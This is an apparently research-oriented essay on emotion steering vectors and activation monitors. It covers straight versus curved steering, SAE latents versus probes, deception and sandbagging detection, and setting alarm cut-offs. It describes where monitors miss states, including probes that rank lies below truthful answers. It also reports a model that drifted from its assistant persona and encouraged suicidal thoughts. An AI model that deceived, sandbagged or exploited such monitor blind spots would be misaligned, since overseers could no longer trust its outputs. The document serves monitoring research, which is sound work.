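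Fear and anger have almost the same valence and arousal in Llama's ratings. Both increased refusal in Llama, but they had opposite effects on gambling in Qwen. This is the closest existing result to a matched pair, and it counts against explaining behaviour by valence and arousal alone. Position may be enough to explain refusal but not gambling.

However, Tak and colleagues gave the vectors the same numerical strength, which doesn't guarantee equally intense emotions. Emotion steering also made the model's choices slightly less consistent. A model that chooses more randomly will accept more bad gambles and reject more good ones, which can look like a change in its attitude to risk. A fair comparison should therefore check for a change in $b$ as well as $\tau$.

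### Straight pushes and curved paths

All these experiments add a fixed vector, which moves activations in a straight line. If the activations normally lie on a curve, the line will leave it. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius 1 and a researcher pushes one of them along the tangent. A push of length 0.5 turns it by 27° and leaves it 1.12 from the centre, while a push of length 2 turns it by 63° and leaves it 2.24 from the centre. No push along that line can turn it by 90°, so it can't reach the opposite side, and stronger pushes only move it further from the activations the model normally produces.

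Moving in a straight line from one typical activation to another has a different problem, because the path cuts across the circle and passes closer to its centre. The midpoint is 0.71 times the radius from the centre when the two points are 90° apart, and at the centre itself when they are opposite.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths between activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. They fitted a curve through the averages, then moved an activation either along the curve or straight from one average to another. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed in order from Monday to Thursday. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't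 neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

They also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it gives without steering:

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far as the path along the fitted curve. The researchers then searched for activations that would make the outputs change naturally from one answer to another. The resulting paths resembled the fitted curve more than the straight line.

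This is good evidence that steering in a straight line can produce unnatural behaviour. It is weaker evidence of a continuum, because a curve fitted through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday will pass through both even if the model has a separate unit for each day. A harder test would be to fit the curve without Tuesday and check whether following it from Monday to Wednesday still produced Tuesday.

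Two other papers found similar problems with straight steering. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions followed a bell curve, and the researchers tried to move its centre from 300 towards 700. Straight steering spread the predictions too widely by the time they reached 500, while steering along the curved path kept their shape. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), which used artificial data, the advantage of curved steering grew with the curvature and the steering strength. But better steering along a curve doesn't prove that the model contains a curve, and *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) explicitly doesn't claim that it does, because its data are finite and clustered.

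Steering in a straight line may do less harm with emotions, since Choi and Weber found little curvature in their map of emotions. But even in a flat space, activations for real texts fill only a limited region, and strong steering can push activations outside it. A reversal at high strength, like the one for anger, should therefore count as weaker evidence than effects at low strength.

### The matched-pair test

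A decisive experiment would compare the effects of vectors for pairs of emotions that people rate as equally pleasant and equally arousing, and that have the same position on the model's own axes. Fear and anger are a natural choice if they meet both conditions, but the experiment should include several pairs because any one could be unusual. Near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" would show how much two vectors' effects can differ when their meanings are almost the same.

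Researchers would steer with each whole vector, then with its valence and arousal parts alone, and then with the remainder $u_e$:

| Vector added | If position does the work | If the specific emotion also matters |
|---|---|---|
| The two whole emotion vectors | Equal effects | Different effects |
| Their valence and arousal parts | The same effects as the whole vectors | Equal effects, without the difference |
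| Their remainders | No effect | The difference returns |
| Random vectors of the same lengths | No effect | No effect |

Researchers would first need to subtract the average of all the emotion vectors. Otherwise the remainders would include whatever emotional texts have in common, and could affect behaviour even if the specific emotion didn't matter.

Steering vectors of equal length can produce emotions of unequal intensity, so the researchers could adjust each vector's strength until people judged the resulting texts equally intense. They could do this at several low strengths and discard any that produce garbled answers. To avoid unnatural activations, they could also repeat the test without adding vectors, replacing the activations for a neutral passage with those from real passages about fear or anger.

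Berg and Kaiser's method would control for shared vocabulary, because the model would read a fixed description of a gamble under steering and then choose between two arbitrary labels with the steering off. Gambling is a good behaviour to test first because fear and anger affect it differently in people. Blackmail would be useful for comparing "desperate" with "nervous", if their positions match closely enough.

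If the pairs had different effects, the next step would be to add a dimension for approach and avoidance, match new pairs on all three dimensions and repeat the test. If the differences then disappeared, position in the three-dimensional space would explain the behaviour. If they persisted after several more dimensions were added, it would be simpler to describe the behaviour by naming the emotion.

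Anthropic's 35 steering effects on preferences already allow a version of the test that takes less work. One could predict each emotion's effect from its valence and arousal and the effects of the other 34. Because any error might be noise, one would make the prediction separately for each half of the steered activities. If "hostile" lowered the scores more than predicted in both halves, and other emotions also had consistent errors, preferences would depend on something besides valence and arousal.

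## What should a monitor read, and where should it alarm?

A monitor reads a model's activations as it runs and raises an alarm when a number computed from them passes a cut-off. A developer might want one to detect harmful requests, deception, or users in distress. Whoever builds the monitor has to choose both the number and the cut-off, and a poor choice of number can make a state undetectable at any cut-off.

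### A state between two latents

In the earlier example, eight evenly spaced latents represent a circle of harmful attitudes. Every point on the circle has length 1, so the attitude is always at full strength, and two neighbouring latents reconstruct each point exactly. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when any single latent's activation reaches 0.7.

A state midway between two latents gives each of them only 0.54, as before, and doesn't set off the alarm. The alarm fails wherever both strengths are below 0.7, which happens between 15.3° and 29.7° in every 45° gap, or 32% of the circle. Finer dictionaries miss more:

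| Latents on the circle | Strength of each neighbour midway | Share of the circle missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 32% |
| 24 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Very many | 0.50 | 40% |

Lowering the cut-off to 0.54 would catch every state on the circle of eight. But it would also let a state at barely half strength set off the alarm if it pointed straight at a latent. So the strength at which an attitude triggers the alarm would depend on where training had put the latents.

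A better reading adds up what the whole group $G$ of latents contributes and takes the length of the result:

$$r = \Big\| \sum_{i \in G} z_i d_i \Big\|.$$

This is 1 everywhere on the circle, so an alarm at 0.7 misses nothing. (Squaring the strengths, adding them and taking the square root isn't enough. Midway between two of the eight latents it gives 0.77 instead of 1, because it ignores the overlap between their directions.)

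How well single latents work depends on the SAE. If the SAE can use only one latent at a time, the nearest latent has a strength of at least 0.92, and an alarm that fires on any of the latents catches everything. A monitor that watches only the latent labelled "cruelty" would still miss most of the circle. Reading the group also requires finding it first, which is hard when many overlapping latents share a manifold. Length alone may not justify an alarm, because on a circle of all the emotions joy has length 1 too, so the monitor would also need the angle.

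### Two states at one position

A monitor that reads only valence and arousal makes the opposite mistake by merging states that can lead to different behaviour. In Llama's own ratings, fear and anger are 0.08 apart on the plane of valence and arousal, while joy and sadness are 2.25 apart. Almost any cut-off that catches anger will therefore catch fear too, yet vectors for the two emotions moved Qwen3-4B's willingness to gamble in opposite directions. Sadness, anger and disgust also lie close together on Choi and Weber's two-dimensional map, although a sad user and an angry one usually need different replies.

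Merging states does no harm if the developer would respond to them in the same way. Valence may be enough for a monitor that checks whether Claude is becoming more sycophantic, since pleasant emotions increased sycophancy whether they were calm or excited. A monitor for reckless choices would need at least one more number, perhaps for approach and avoidance. The developer could keep the plane as a summary and add a separate reading for each state that needs its own response.

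### Latents compared with probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE latents with ordinary probes for detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. A linear probe on the whole activation scored 1.0 on prompts like those it had trained on and 0.999 on prompts from other sources. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. About 20 together could, but they did worse on prompts from other sources.

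Part of the problem is that the SAE discards relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUROC was about 0.001 lower on the training prompts but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chats reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039.

The need for 20 latents could mean that the SAE divided up a continuum of harmful intent, or that there are 20 separate kinds of harm. The linear probe's success is easier to interpret. A linear probe reads one direction, so on the circle it would catch only a quarter of the states at a cut-off of 0.7. The probe caught nearly all harmful prompts, so it must have found something they share.

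That shared property may be something other than harm. In an early version of the data, the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. Smith and colleagues noticed this because one of the best SAE latents responded to question marks, and they corrected the data for both methods. The SAE was therefore useful for checking the examples, even though it made a worse monitor.

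Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE probes improve on ordinary methods across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising happiness in tweets. For each task, they picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data, then picked again with SAE probes as an extra option. They picked SAE probes for 14 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. SAE probes also had no advantage when examples were scarce, categories were rare or some labels were wrong. SAE probes did improve as they read more latents, as one would expect if most concepts are spread over several.

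In describing SAE probes that detect personal information, Goodfire objects that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and data that barely change between training and use. This may be true of many benchmarks, but it applies less to these two studies. Kantamneni and colleagues tested wrong labels and eight tasks in which the data changed, and ordinary probes often did better on those eight tasks. Smith and colleagues tested unfamiliar prompts.

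### Deception is harder

In a newer comparison, *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the two methods about equal, but only because both did badly. They trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on lies told for other reasons. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 2 27B. The last column is for a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on, using activations from the model after a follow-up question asking whether it had been deceptive.

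| What the model lies about | Activations | SAE latents | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Having hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

A score of 0.35 is worse than guessing, because truthful answers tended to get higher readings than lies. In another model, Mistral Small 3.1, the score for the same kind of lie was even lower, at 0.13. The probe had found a real difference between the answers but ranked them in the wrong order. For deception, then, the choice of training examples seems to matter more than the choice between latents and activations.

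A more promising approach is to read a few dimensions chosen because they generalise. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-played deception. On reports about insider trading, a probe that used the whole activation scored 0.706, while one that used only about 15 principal components scored 0.929. On sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task), the scores were 0.606 and 0.832.

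Those scores are upper limits, because the search for the best components used labelled examples of the new kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars therefore also had a language model read descriptions of 100 components and pick those most likely to generalise. The resulting 19 components scored 0.881 and 0.662, still better than the whole activation. The components that the original probe relied on most did not help, probably because they reflected details of the role-play. These results come from only one model and one training set, but they suggest that a monitor can work better when it reads a small subspace than when it reads one latent or the whole activation.

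Adding more probes does not make up for choosing poor ones. Shah and colleagues combined their 55 harm probes by taking the highest reading, and the combined monitor's accuracy fell to 65% on new data. The probes pointed in almost the same direction, so they mostly made the same mistakes.

### Persona vectors as graded readings

These comparisons cover harmful intent and deception but not distress. They also treat each case as a yes-or-no question, whereas distress and many character traits come in degrees. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a graded reading for traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 52 of the same traits in gpt-oss-20b. Each model answered questions under instructions to show a trait or to avoid it, and the trait's vector is the average activation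 for the first set of answers minus the average for the second. The reading for a new response is how far its activation extends along that vector. But the vector comes from the two extremes, so a reading halfway between them doesn't necessarily mean that a response is half as sycophantic. Researchers would need responses that people had rated at intermediate levels to find out what such a reading means.

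Zeng and colleagues also show that turning a graded score into a label discards information. They had a judge model score how strongly each trait appeared in the models' answers, from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. Moving the first cut-off to 65 or 75 changed no labels, but moving the second to 5 or 15 changed up to ten labels per model. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b was labelled "steerable" because steering added 10.3 points, only 0.3 above the cut-off, which a reader can't tell from the label alone.

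*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a model's whole character. Its axis runs from the average of many role-played characters, such as ghosts and jesters, to the model's default assistant. When Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, it moved away from the assistant end over several turns and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A graded reading could reveal this movement before any reply was harmful, though one conversation can't show how often it would do so.

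Emotion vectors also give graded readings, but zero isn't a sensible cut-off. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude twelve messages meant to evoke different emotions, including one from a user whose home was being broken into. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve, perhaps because Claude was preparing a kind reply. Because these vectors don't track a lasting state, a monitor for lasting distress would have to combine readings from a whole conversation.

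### How sure is the reading?

A reading near a boundary is less trustworthy than one far from it, and Choi and Weber used this to estimate uncertainty. In their study of Reddit comments, activations for wrong answers lay closer to the boundary between two emotions. They therefore trained a second set of classifiers to predict whether an answer was right from the distances at every layer.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting "wrong" | AUROC |
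|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.6% | 69.4% | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.7% | 82.2% | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.1% | 75.6% | 0.82 |

The predictions were also well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 30% chance of being right were right about 30% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual frequency was about one percentage point. But a classifier can be well calibrated without being useful. In Gemma's data 30.6% of the answers were right, so a classifier that gave every answer a 30.6% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated, yet it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence that distance from the boundary carries information is therefore the AUROC.

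Using this method in a monitor would be harder than the test suggests. Choi and Weber used the correct answer to choose which boundary to measure from. A monitor wouldn't have that answer, so it would have to check the boundary between the model's answer and every other emotion. It should also read the length of the activation within the emotion group, so that it doesn't classify a comment with no emotion as mixed.

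### Setting a cut-off by the cost of mistakes

Even a well-calibrated reading doesn't show where to raise an alarm. Doctors face the same problem with conditions such as ADHD. Toffalini and colleagues note that a diagnosis can help decide who gets services or support at school without marking a natural boundary.

A monitor's cut-off can be justified in the same way, by its consequences. Let $p$ be the probability that a case is real, $C_M$ the cost of missing a real one and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. An alarm is worthwhile when $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, or

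$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm at a probability of about 1%. A false alarm about distress does little harm if the model only mentions a helpline, but it does much more if an employee reads a private conversation, so the cut-off for that response should be higher. One graded reading can serve both purposes with two cut-offs, and neither has to mark the point where distress begins.

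Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, weighted errors in this way for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the cut-off that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. The weights apply to rates, and harmless requests are far more common than attacks, so these weights don't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, one miss would count about as much as 100 false alarms.

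### Rare cases

The rarer attacks are, the less likely an alarm is to be real. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected raised an alarm on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 requests, the probe would catch 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 700 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine would be real. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

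Probabilities need correcting for the same reason. If half of a probe's training examples were harmful, a calibrated reading of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If only one case in 1,000 is harmful in use, the same reading means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. A developer who compared the uncorrected 90% with a cut-off of 1% would raise far too many alarms.

### Checking the cut-off on ordinary cases

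A cut-off that works on one kind of text can fail on another. Moustafa and colleagues used a standard cut-off of 0.5 throughout, and one probe for Mistral Small 3.1 detected 99% of the lies about identity, 76% of the wrong answers to hazardous questions, 10% of the lies about the user's gender and none of the lies about having hazardous knowledge.

Even the 76% is less impressive than it looks, because the probe's AUROC on those answers was only 0.31. If it flagged a share $f$ of the truthful answers, at least 76% of the lies scored higher than the remaining $1-f$, so

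$$0.76\,(1-f) \le 0.31.$$

Allowing for rounding, the probe must have flagged at least 58% of the truthful answers. The share of real cases that a monitor catches is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often it also flags ordinary cases.

A long text also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. One of Google's experimental probes, which used the highest scores from anywhere in a text, raised an alarm on 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but on 82% of ordinary prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If each token had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tokens would produce at least one about 1% of the time, and 100,000 tokens would do so 63% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but a developer should still test a cut-off on conversations as long as those the monitor will read.

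The ordinary cases should include harmless ones that resemble the target. For a cyberattack monitor, these are questions about famous breaches or requests to check code for weaknesses, and Google's selected probe raised an alarm on 6.7% of them. Kramár and colleagues gave these false alarms a weight of only 2 in their final score because they considered an occasional one acceptable. A distress monitor would need similar cases, such as sad novels, news reports and nurses asking about overdoses, though its developer might weigh false alarms on them quite differently.

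### Borderline cases

A monitor can refer borderline cases to a second model instead of deciding every case itself. Kramár and colleagues used two cut-offs on one probe. The monitor did nothing below the lower cut-off, raised an alarm above the upper one, and passed prompts in between to a language model. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates was large. The combination also cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.

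Setting two cut-offs and reviewing the readings between them is a sensible way to treat a continuum, because it spends the most effort where a small difference in the reading would otherwise decide the outcome. But it relies on middle readings coming from doubtful cases. The midway state on the circle was at full strength, yet it read only 0.54 on each latent, so a middle band from 0.4 to 0.7 would send it for review as though it were doubtful. Two cut-offs can't fix this, because each reading mixes how strong a state is with which kind it is.

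### When the model changes

A new version of a model can shift every reading even when users write the same things. Suppose readings on ordinary text follow a bell curve and the developer sets the cut-off to give false alarms 1% of the time. If the new version raises every reading by half a standard deviation, the same cut-off gives false alarms 3.4% of the time.

The best layer to read may change too. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Those models come from different companies, so versions of one model may differ less. Lu and colleagues found that the main axes of character in Gemma 2 27B were nearly identical before and after its training as an assistant. The leading axis also ordered characters similarly across Gemma, Qwen and Llama, with correlations above 0.92. This is a reason to expect the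 concept to carry over, but the cut-off may not, because characters can keep the same order while their scores change.

Cut-offs on single latents are the least likely to carry over to a new version of the model, because a new version usually needs a new SAE, which may divide the same manifold in different places. The length within a whole group of latents should be more stable, though nobody seems to have tested this for a monitor.

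Developers can check for such changes by running a fixed set of texts through every version. The set should include ordinary conversations, to show whether the false-alarm rate has changed, and examples that people have rated from mild to severe, to show whether the readings still rise in the right order. A new cut-off is enough if only the scale has moved, but the developer needs a new probe if the order has changed.

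The labels can drift as well as the model. Toffalini and colleagues describe how autism diagnoses have become more common, including among higher-functioning people, so a sample of diagnosed people today differs from one collected decades ago. Similarly, if reviewers gradually start counting milder conversations as distress, a monitor recalibrated on their latest labels will raise more alarms even if the model and its users haven't changed. Having new reviewers re-rate some old examples would show whether the standard had changed.
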